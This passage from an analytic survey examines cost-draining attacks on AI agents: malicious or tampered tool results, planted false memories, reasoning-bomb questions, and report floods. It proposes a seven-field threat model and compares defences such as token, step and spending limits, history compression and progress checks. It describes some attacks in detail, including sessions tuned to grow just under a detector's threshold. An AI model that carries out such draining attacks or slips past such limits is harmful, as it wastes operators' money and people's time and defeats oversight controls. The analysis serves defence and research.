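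| OverServe, Yu and colleagues | A customer's request and a tool that the customer submits | Changes to the agent, its existing tools or the pace of updates to the service | Software company |
| AgentDoS, Luo and colleagues | Requests sent to an agent through a public web page | Dishonest developers, a compromised machine, the model's own computing | Whoever runs the agent |

The attacker in *Persistent Billable State* has the least power. They can read the requests that reach the tool and adapt later answers to them, but they can't see the rest of the conversation or the bill. The threat model starts when the agent calls the tool, so it doesn't address how often an attacker would get that far. Only the eight padding sessions tested exactly this situation, and differences in caching prevented a fair comparison of their total cost. The dollar figures come from the 243 main sessions, in which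 one of the six attacks also rewrote tool descriptions. The most extreme session used a different attack, so its factor of 14,293 didn't depend on rewriting them.

Chen and colleagues allow a more powerful attacker but assume a much better-equipped defender. They trust the operator's host and a gateway through which every model and tool call must pass. They also trust the infrastructure to count tokens correctly and enforce output limits, and the company's own systems to show whether each step of a task is really complete.

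Before each call, the gateway reserves the most tokens the call could use, and afterwards it releases the unused tokens. If a task has a cap of 100,000 tokens and has used 92,000, the gateway refuses a call that might need 10,000, even if the call would have used only 3,000. As long as no call exceeds its reservation, the total can't exceed the cap, whatever the attacker writes.

This guarantee depends on the assumptions. If a call uses more than its reservation, the host can stop the task but can't undo the spending. The assumptions also suit a company's customer-service platform better than a personal assistant on a laptop. In the threat model for Clawdrain, Dong, Guo and colleagues let the attacker publish a malicious skill, corrupt a legitimate skill's dependency, or trick the agent into writing the malicious skill itself. A skill can include code, which might call a paid service without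 going through any gateway.

If the attacker can alter database records, the host must check progress against company records that the attacker can't alter. Otherwise, the attacker could make a finished step look unfinished. The cap would still hold, but the agent might use all of it without completing the task.

OverServe's attack works only when the service is busy, but the software company tests the customer's tool on a quiet service, where the tool passes if it reports completion within two calls. The attack also depends on flat pricing, because the attacker would have to pay for every call if the company charged per call.

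Luo and colleagues leave out the model's own computing because most agents use outside providers, which keep one customer's load from affecting another's. That should mean fewer outages, but it doesn't reduce the bill. Their tests also let the attacker do slightly more than send requests, because the requests referred to very large files that the researchers had put on their own server. Anyone can host a file, so this makes the attack only slightly harder, but an agent that couldn't download from unknown sites would be safe from those particular attacks.

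### A model with seven fields

None of these models covers the whole class, but other work supplies some of the missing parts. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who use free trials or subscriptions. The provider pays for their computing and usually limits the number of requests, not the computing each one needs. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) separates how hostile text reaches a model from how long it lasts. For example, an instruction hidden in a coding agent's settings file arrives once but can take effect every time the agent reads the file.

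The model below is a synthesis of these and older sources, none of which proposes it as a whole.

| Field | What it records | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | User, author of content the agent reads, tool supplier, compromised service, fellow agent, or holder of a stolen key | The four models above; the survey by Zhang and colleagues for fellow agents; Sysdig's research for stolen keys |
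| Payer | Who bears the cost of the extra work | Yu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Resource | What the attack uses up, such as tokens, memory, time or attention | Luo and colleagues for memory and disk space; Chen and colleagues for tokens; OWASP's agent threats for attention |
| Lever | What the attacker increases: context, output or steps | *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues |
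| Binding limit | Which limit stops the extra work first | *Persistent Billable State*; Handley and Rescorla |
| Persistence | How long the effect lasts after the first contact | Luo and colleagues; *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* |
| Attacker's cost and gain | What the attacker spends, and what they get from the attack | Meadows for cost; Buterin for both |

An attacker can hold more than one position. The customer in OverServe is both a user and a tool supplier, and the attack needs both roles. The list of positions is also incomplete. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* describes an attacker who trains the model, and *Chatter Attack* (2026) includes dishonest resellers, who pass customers' requests on to a model and can alter them on the way. A reseller that charges by the token would have a reason to make the answers longer.

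Persistence strongly affects the resources an attacker needs. Files that an agent never deletes let an attacker spread the work over many visits, and an agent's long-term memory can extend an attack further. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies false memories that lie dormant until a later session, and includes endless loops and retries among the goals an attacker might plant. The attacker would need to plant such a memory only once, and it could drain the victim's computing and money in every session that used it.

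The attacker's knowledge has no field of its own because it mostly affects the cost. Someone who can't see inside a model can often find an expensive input by trial and error, but has to pay for the trials. The table also leaves out what the defender controls, because this describes the victim's system and is the same for every attack. An analyst should write it down once, before filling in the fields, and check it against the attacker's position, because a spending cap gives little protection if the attacker has an administrator's key.

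### Three cases

The table applies the model to three attacks. In *Persistent Billable State*, the attacker tampers with a tool result. In *ReasoningBomb*, the attacker asks a model provider's free chatbot a question that takes a lot of computing to answer. In the third, the attacker has an agent write a flood of reports and sends them to the volunteers who maintain a free software project, a deliberate version of what happened to curl.

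| Field | Tampered tool result | Question to a free chatbot | Flood of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Compromised service | User with several accounts | Author of content, but people read it |
| Payer | Operator | Model provider | The volunteers |
| Resource | Money, through input tokens | Computing time on shared machines | Hours of skilled attention |
| Lever | Context and steps | Output, mostly hidden reasoning | Number of reports, and time needed to check each one |
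| Binding limit | Session budget, or the agent's turn limit if there is no budget | Questions allowed per account, then the provider's capacity | Hours the volunteers have |
| Persistence | Until the session ends, and again whenever an agent calls the tool | Until the answer is finished | Until someone has checked or rejected the report |
| Attacker's cost and gain | Breaking into the service, then almost nothing per session; no obvious gain | Opening accounts and finding the question; slower service for a rival's users | A small AI bill; perhaps time to exploit a real flaw |

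In the tampered-tool case, a cost ratio worked out for a single victim would understate the damage per dollar the attacker spends, because nearly all of the attacker's cost comes before the first victim. If the break-in costs $1,000 and each session loses the operator about 70 cents, the typical loss in the main experiments, the attacker needs roughly 1,400 sessions before the victims have lost as much as the attacker spent. That many sessions is unrealistic against one small company but easy to reach if thousands of agents use the service. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* makes the same point about text, since one poisoned page affects every system that reads it, with no further effort by the attacker.

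The free chatbot shows why the binding limit has to be the right kind, since two users can ask the same number of questions and use very different amounts of computing. Liu and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-looking questions that led reasoning models to produce an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens, which would cost 77 cents at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. An account limited to ten such questions a day could use $7.70 of computing at list prices, while ten ordinary questions might use a small fraction of that. In a simulation, attack requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64% of the computing time, so each took about 16 times as long as an ordinary request. The provider's actual cost would be lower than the list price, especially if it runs free accounts on a smaller model.

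The attacker here has to keep sending requests, which gives the provider repeated chances to notice the accounts. In the first case, by contrast, the operator might see only an honest employee using an approved tool.

The flood of reports fits the fields less well. Suppose an agent writes 20,000 tokens to produce a convincing report, which costs the sender 80 cents. The curl project estimates that its team spends 1.5 to 12 hours on each report. At an assumed $50 an hour, the loss is $75 to $600, for a cost ratio of about 94 to 750. This is well within the range that makes an attack attractive, even though no AI system belonging to the victims did any work.

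In the flood, AI reduces the effort the attacker needs, whereas in the other two cases it increases the resources the victim's work takes. An operator could reduce the harm in those two cases by changing how the system runs, but the flood's victims have no host or token budget to adjust. If they used an AI system to sort the reports, the attacker could try to drain that system as well.

### Does the attacker have to intend the waste?

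A cost-based attack requires an attacker who wants the extra work, but excess work can also happen without one. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose launch attracted so much traffic that the service ran short of capacity and failed for some users. Its developers had also underestimated how much computing the model's reasoning would take. Users who aren't attackers can also add to a company's costs. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that polite and wordy users had cost the company "tens of millions of dollars".

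An analyst can still fill in the payer, the resource, the lever, the binding limit and the persistence for an accident. This is useful because victims often can't tell an accident from an attack. A tool that returns repeated timeout errors may be broken or hostile, and the gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* would stop the resulting loop in either case.

The person whose request causes the failure may also be innocent. For example, an ordinary user can crash an agent whose memory an attacker has nearly filled. In the tampered-tool case, an honest user makes the request that starts the spending, and the agent makes the calls. The relevant intent is that of whoever arranged for the work to be excessive, and that person may not appear in the logs.

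However, a threat model can't ignore intent altogether, because attackers adapt. Zhang and colleagues, in *Persistent Billable State*, constructed sessions that grew just slowly enough to stay below their own detector's threshold. A corrupted record might cause equally slow growth by chance, but only an attacker could respond to a lower threshold by slowing the growth further. An operator who tests a detector only against past accidents will therefore overestimate how well it works.

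A sensible compromise is to stop excess work regardless of intent, but to design the limits assuming an adaptive attacker. Incident records can then list intent as deliberate, accidental or unknown. "Unknown" will be common, and it is better than inferring a motive from the size of the bill.

### Does stolen computing belong?

Fitting this threat model isn't enough to make something a cost-based attack. For example, the model can describe someone who resells access to a stolen account. The attacker's position is holder of a stolen key, the payer is the account's owner, and the lever is the number of calls. The binding limit is the most the account may spend, and the effect lasts until the owner cancels the key.

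The last field records what the attacker gains, which separates resource hijacking from waste. One test is whether the attacker would still attack if the output were worthless. The reseller would not, and neither would the attacker behind LeechHijack's malicious tool, so both are hijacking resources. Somebody who used a stolen key to run pointless requests until a competitor's budget ran out would be causing waste, because they have no use for the output.

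*Persistent Billable State* excludes stolen keys for another reason. Its attacker never has the victim's credentials, so every extra call has to come from the victim's own host, which can refuse to make it. A thief with the key can call the model provider directly. Even a well-designed host would never see those calls, and only a limit on the account itself would stop them. Including thieves in the threat model therefore changes what the defender has to control, even if the bill looks the same.

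### Is the model too broad?

The seven fields also describe the 1996 flood that took down Panix. The attacker was an outsider sending false connection requests, the resource was space in the server's queue, and the lever was the number of requests. Each request held its place in the queue until it timed out. A model of attacks on AI agents that also fits a flood from 1996 may only be a general model of denial of service with some new examples.

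The threat model would be somewhat narrower if it required attacks to do harm by causing extra work. That would exclude the single malformed message that crashes a computer and the wrong passwords that lock somebody's account. But it would still include most floods and the inputs that Crosby and Wallach designed to overload hash tables. To exclude those as well, the model would have to require that the victim's AI system does the extra work or decides how much of it to do. This would include the tampered tool and the free chatbot but exclude the flood of reports. It would also include a crawler that an AI company's agent sends back to the same website thousands of times, although the website's owner may use no AI.

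There is a good case for going further and modelling only billed AI work. An analyst can then calculate the dollar cost of any session from the provider's token counts. It is also clearer who is responsible. When Zhang and colleagues reported the problem described in *Persistent Billable State* to the maintainers of a widely used MCP software kit, the maintainers closed the report on the grounds that limiting what goes back to the model is the host's job. That is debatable, but the host is at least able to act on the problem.

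A narrow threat model also allows stronger guarantees. Chen and colleagues can prove that spending stays below a cap because every token passes through one ledger. They track time and the number of calls separately, and the proof doesn't cover either. A reviewer's attention has no comparable ledger, and before opening a suspicious report, nobody can reserve the maximum number of hours it might take.

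A model limited to billed work leaves out some victims. The free chatbot's users pay nothing, so the provider's loss and other people's delays wouldn't count. Nor would any of the 36 flaws that Luo and colleagues found, because they fill memory or disks. Under such a narrow model, a defence could also count as successful when it replaces a $50 bill with a day's outage. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating an interrupted task as one of the attacker's goals, but that already includes a harm that doesn't appear on the bill.

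An engineer building a host for a pay-per-use agent needs the narrow model, since it specifies what to measure and what to block. The seven fields are more useful earlier, when an organisation is working out which of its systems an outsider could drain and who would suffer. They can show that its main exposure is a public chatbot or an overworked review team, which the engineer's cap would not protect.

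## Which defences work across the class?

Switching an agent off stops every attack on it, so a defence that works against many attacks doesn't prove they are related. A better test is whether the defence cuts the extra work while legitimate tasks still finish. If the same defence does this whether an attack runs up bills, causes delays or exhausts quotas, operators benefit from treating the attacks as one class.

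### Limits on requests

The simplest control limits how many requests each user can send in a given time. It works well against a flood of requests that all cost about the same, but not when some requests cost far more than others, as the free chatbot example showed. Suppose an operator allows each user 60 requests an hour, and a normal request costs 2 cents. The limit holds a user's spending to $1.20 an hour. If every request costs $3.40, like the most expensive session in *Persistent Billable State*, the same limit allows $204 an hour. To get back to $1.20, the operator would have to allow only about one request every three hours.

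Singh and colleagues recommend strict caps on what the work uses, including processor time, memory, bandwidth and generated tokens.

A limit per user also depends on the operator being able to tell users apart. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, note that attackers can get around such limits with fake accounts or botnets. And if a malicious tool causes the extra work, the limit may never be triggered, because an honest user has sent only one request.

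### Limits on tokens and steps

A limit on the work itself applies however the work began. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues built a defence from four limits, which the host checks before each new call to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. These are the moderate ones:

| Limit | The host stops the session if |
|---|---|
| Size | Input exceeds 20,000 tokens in one turn or 50,000 in the session |
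| Growth | Input grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than 2,000 if that is over three times the first call's input |
| Steps | The agent exceeds 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 tool calls in a turn or 15 in total |
| Spending | The session has cost more than $0.10 at list prices |

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attack sessions under each of the three settings, and the limits stopped all 41 each time. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so this shows only that the limits stop attacks that don't adapt to them. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23, and a provider's cap on message size stopped the other two before they reached the defence.

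The growth limit usually triggered first. Without it, five of the six kinds of attack ran for two to four more turns. Zhang and colleagues also built seven sessions that between them triggered every limit, including some that grew too slowly to trigger the growth limit. The four limits together stopped all seven, and the most expensive session cost 10.5 cents.

The moderate growth limit raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,050 honest runs. At that rate, a company running 10,000 tasks a day would get about 19 false alarms daily. However, those runs lasted at most eight turns, and the limit on consecutive steps interrupted all 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues then made that limit depend on how fast the history was growing. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. But the researchers had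 used the same 60 workflows to design the rule, so this wasn't an independent test.

An attacker can also work within a limit. Zhou and colleagues tested token caps and tool-call limits against their malicious tools. The limits held down the worst-case cost, but with most models the attack still succeeded and used as much of the limit as it could. If a task needs 3 tool calls and the limit is 15, an attacker can still make the agent use five times as many calls as it needs.

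Another option is to use models that waste less computation. The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers methods that train a model to reason briefly, stop it once it is certain enough, or match its reasoning budget to the question's difficulty. Most of these methods aim to save money on legitimate requests, and few researchers have tested them against someone trying to defeat them. The survey also found hardly any such defences designed for agents.

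### Spending caps

Long inputs, long reasoning and repeated calls all add to the same bill, so a dollar cap covers all three, but it is hard to enforce. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overrunning their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. The most expensive cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for such failures, so the cases show that they recur but not how common they are.

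Many hosts add up the cost only after each call, so their spending caps can stop the next call but not the one that exceeds the budget. Zhang and colleagues' cap works this way, which is why one session reached 10.5 cents. The overshoot would be far larger if a single call could cost $5.

A cap can also fail when several agents share it. Suppose $1 remains and ten agents check the balance at once. Each sees $1 and spends 80 cents, for a total of $8. When Khan reproduced this kind of error, the agents overspent in all 30 trials, but they never overspent with a lock that let only one agent use the balance at a time. Khan also wrote a version in the programming language Rust that won't compile if the code copies a budget. It did no better than the lock in these trials, but a programmer can forget to add a lock.

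Reserving money before each call fixes the problem of late checks, but it requires an estimate of the call's cost. Khan's default method reserved four to six times the actual cost. At five times the actual cost, the system would block a 25-cent call in a session with $1 left. Counting the tokens exactly removed nearly all of this excess. However, it added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call, or roughly one and a half to three minutes over a hundred calls, which is some of the delay that other attackers want to cause.

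Hidden reasoning makes the estimate even harder. Khan warns that for several families of reasoning models, the usual output limit doesn't restrict the hidden reasoning that the provider bills for. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's reasoning settings, with the spending cap as a backup.

Operators can't expect the tools they connect to supply these limits. Zhang and colleagues read the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for MCP servers and the software that connects them. They could verify safeguards in only 17. One repository limited cost, and none had all four kinds of limit. The audit couldn't detect limits that operators set when they install the software. It also didn't measure how many hosts lack limits, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should enforce them.

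### Compressing or deleting the history

The host can also make each step cheaper by keeping less of the history. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks in which the agent needed earlier tool results, using models from two providers. One policy kept everything, another replaced old tool results with a marker, and the third replaced them with short lists of facts, which the host extracted by fixed rules without another model call.

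With compression, the agents completed 10 of the 12 tasks on one provider and 11 on the other, but with deletion they completed only 2 on each. In a separate set of tasks where the tool kept adding useless material, keeping the full history cost 21 to 36% more than compressing or deleting it.

Those tasks had only three tool steps, and the savings should grow with the number of calls. In the earlier example of a 20-call attack, the model read 610,000 input tokens because every 3,000-token result stayed in the history. If the host kept the newest result whole and cut the older ones to 300 tokens, the total would fall to about 148,000. The agent would still make 20 calls, so trimming works best with a limit on steps.

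Compression lowers an operator's bill, saves a subscriber's quota and leaves more memory free on a shared server, so it helps whoever bears the loss. But it depends on knowing which facts to keep. That is fairly easy when a tool returns an order number and a delivery date, and much harder when it returns a web page. Compression also doesn't stop a decoy problem from making the model reason for a long time in a single call.

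### Checks on progress

A fixed budget stops a long legitimate task at the same point as a draining attack. Zhang and colleagues tried a budget that grows as the agent makes progress. It starts at 10 cents and rises to 13 and then 16 cents when the host confirms that the agent has reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims don't count. With this budget, the agent completed 22 of 24 long tasks, compared with 13 under a fixed budget of 10 cents.

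Much of that difference may come from the extra money. The fixed budget interrupted nine tasks, each with nine of its ten milestones complete. A fixed budget of 13 cents might have let most of them finish without any progress checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues build progress checks into the whole task. Before the agent starts, the host divides the task into subtasks and decides how to use the company's own records to confirm that each one is complete. For example, a refund might count as complete only when it appears in the order database.

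The host gives each subtask a non-renewable token budget based on how many tokens similar work needed in honest runs. When the agent finishes a subtask, the host replaces the conversation with a short structured summary, so padding from one subtask doesn't carry over to the next. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host can restart it from the last confirmed state. The host allows at most three restarts per task, and they share a reserve of 10% of the task's total budget.

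Chen and colleagues tested this on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark made up mostly of simulated customer-service work. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of subtasks but no token budgets, gateway or recovery system. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens per task, undefended → defended | Tasks completed, undefended → defended |
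|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 → 179,800 | 76% → 76% |
| 128 KB of padding, added up to four times | 274,700 → 212,800 | 57% → 43% |
| 512 KB of padding in one tool result | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 → 207,200 | 43% → 48% |

The defence reduced token use by 22.5% against repeated padding, 76.9% against one huge result and 5.1% against false errors. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the largest reduction was also against the huge result, at about 74%.

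The defence's token saving against repeated padding disappears if one counts only completed tasks. The undefended agent used about 482,000 tokens for each task it completed, and the defended agent used about 495,000. With the defence, each failed task used fewer tokens, but more tasks failed. An operator who mainly wants a lower bill might accept this, but might not if its customers need answers.

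With the recovery system, the defended agent completed 58% of tasks under repeated padding, 64% with one huge result and 55% with false errors, averaged over all attack intensities. Without it, the agent completed 21%, 23% and 31%. A budget that only stopped the work would therefore have let the attacker block most tasks.

Token use on honest tasks changed little overall with the protection, rising by 0.2% with Qwen and falling by 1.4% with DeepSeek. Telecom tasks used 9.1% more tokens with Qwen and 4.6% more with DeepSeek. Qwen's success rate fell by 5 percentage points on retail tasks and rose by 10 on airline tasks, but each of these two changes amounts to about two tasks and may be due to chance.

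It is unclear how much of this machinery is necessary. The undefended agent had no token budget, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare their system with a simple cap. Limiting the size of tool results might have produced much of the largest saving. Besides the trusted gateway, the system needs tasks whose completion the host can check. A refund is such a task, but for an agent researching an open question, it may be impossible to say in advance what would count as progress.

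### Making the requester pay first

All the controls so far limit the victim's work, but a defence can also make the attacker do more work. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed that a sender's computer should solve a small problem before a mail system accepts a message. They presented this as a way to control access to any shared resource, including mail systems. They were mainly concerned with junk mail that takes up people's attention, so a defence against draining people's time is older than most of the attacks on computers described here.

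Dwork and Naor called the problem a pricing function. It takes moderate effort to solve, its answer is easy to check, and solving many such problems together saves almost no effort. The last property stops an attacker from doing the work once and reusing it, as Crosby and Wallach's attacker could. In one of their examples, Dwork and Naor describe a problem that takes 10 seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. At that rate, one machine could send at most 8,640 messages a day. People could exempt friends and mailing lists, and a central authority could let approved bulk senders pay a fee instead.

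Client puzzles apply the same idea to floods of connection requests. The server reserves resources for a connection only after it has checked the client's solution to a puzzle (*Proof-of-Agentness*, 2026). Some websites now use similar "proof-of-work" gates against crawlers. One called Anubis makes a visitor's browser do a calculation before it can open the site (*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, 2026). Anubis's documentation recommends combining it with stronger methods, such as identifying bots by their technical characteristics.

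These gates suit web pages much better than agents. In tests of another system, *NGCaptcha* (2025), a browser typically solved the puzzle in one or two seconds, and the server could check the answer with very little computation. If an attacker rents a processor for 4 cents an hour, a two-second puzzle costs them about 0.002 cents. The faulty crawler that hit Read the Docs cost the site about 0.007 cents per megabyte, so a puzzle for each megabyte would have made the crawler's owner pay roughly a third as much as the site. But if the puzzle protects an agent whose tasks cost 50 cents, the operator pays more than 20,000 times as much as the attacker. To make the attacker pay even 1% of the operator's cost, the puzzle would have to take seven and a half minutes, and few honest users would wait that long.

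Kumar, Roh and colleagues designed "reasoning gates", which use up an agent's tokens instead. These are word puzzles that require general knowledge and several steps of reasoning. A website generates them in advance, and an agent has to solve some of them to get access. Solving them cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. An agent using a browser took two to five minutes to get through, and one connecting through MCP took 17 seconds. People took 11 minutes and solved only some of the puzzles, so a site would need another way to let people in.

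The gates were difficult for leading models of 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7, but newer models may solve them with less effort. Other kinds of challenge are already much less useful than they were. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites tests in which challenge-based defences were broadly ineffective against seven commercial solving services and six agents.

A reasoning gate also makes an agent do extra reasoning, as an OverThink decoy does, but it does so openly. Kumar and Roh led the research on both. If gates became common, a hostile website could disguise a draining attack as a gate, and an agent would struggle to tell the two apart.

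Making the requester pay a fee or solve a computational puzzle helps only if the attacker is the requester. When an attacker tampers with a tool's results, the honest operator's agent makes the requests, so the victim would have to pay or solve the puzzle. Exempting approved tools from the requirement doesn't help either, because the attacker controls a tool that the operator approved.

### How attackers can use or avoid the limits

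A hard limit gives an attacker a way to stop the work, as the example of one workload under four limits showed. If a legitimate task normally costs 9 cents and the cap is 10 cents, an attacker can interrupt it by adding slightly more than a cent of useless work. Separate budgets for each user or subtask keep one drain from stopping everything else, much as the joint guidance's priority tiers protect essential work.

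Attackers can also spread a drain over many sessions. Suppose honest sessions cost 2 cents each, and a malicious tool raises 1,000 sessions a day to 9 cents. A cap of 10 cents per session never triggers, yet the operator loses about $25,000 a year. A cap on the whole account could catch this, but once the attacker had used up the budget, it would also stop every other user's work. An alert for a rise in the average cost per session would avoid that interruption, provided the operator knows what the average should be.

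Defences that use a language model can themselves become targets. *SHIELD* (2026) describes a model that screens requests for attempts to drain another model. To protect the screening model, it has a small token budget, and any request that exhausts the budget is treated as suspicious. Complicated but legitimate requests might therefore be flagged too.

A limit protects only the resource it measures. A call to an outside service may use few tokens but still burden that service, so Chen and colleagues limit tool calls separately, to 400 per task in their tests. On a flat-fee plan, a spending cap may never trigger, because the extra work doesn't raise the bill. A monthly electricity budget doesn't prevent a phone's battery from being drained in an afternoon.

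### Which controls carry over?

The table shows which resources each control can protect. Except in the last two columns, the entries apply when an AI system does the extra work. Some entries are inferences from how the controls work, because researchers have mostly tested whether the controls protect tokens and money.

| Control | Operator's money | Token quota | Delay and energy | Outside services | People's time |
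|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | No |
| Limit on steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the steps ask for approval |
| Spending cap | Yes | Only if use is billed | Only if use is billed | Little | No |
| Compressed history | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Progress checks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, against repeated calls | No |
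| Puzzle before access | Only if the attacker sends the request | Only if the attacker sends the request | Only if the attacker sends the request | Yes, if the service sets the puzzle | Against bulk messages |

Limits on tokens and steps, compressed histories and progress checks help against lost money, exhausted quotas and delay because they reduce the work that causes all three. This supports treating the three harms as one class when an AI system does the work. A spending cap, the most obvious defence against denial of wallet, works less well against exhausted quotas and delay.

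Outside services and people benefit mainly from request limits and computational puzzles. Both controls worked against floods and junk mail long before agents existed, so they are evidence for a broad class of resource attacks rather than one specific to AI. They also protect people poorly when each item takes a long time to check. By the curl project's estimates, ten worthless security reports would take up 15 to 120 hours of its team's time, while solving a 10-second puzzle for each would take the sender less than two minutes of computing.
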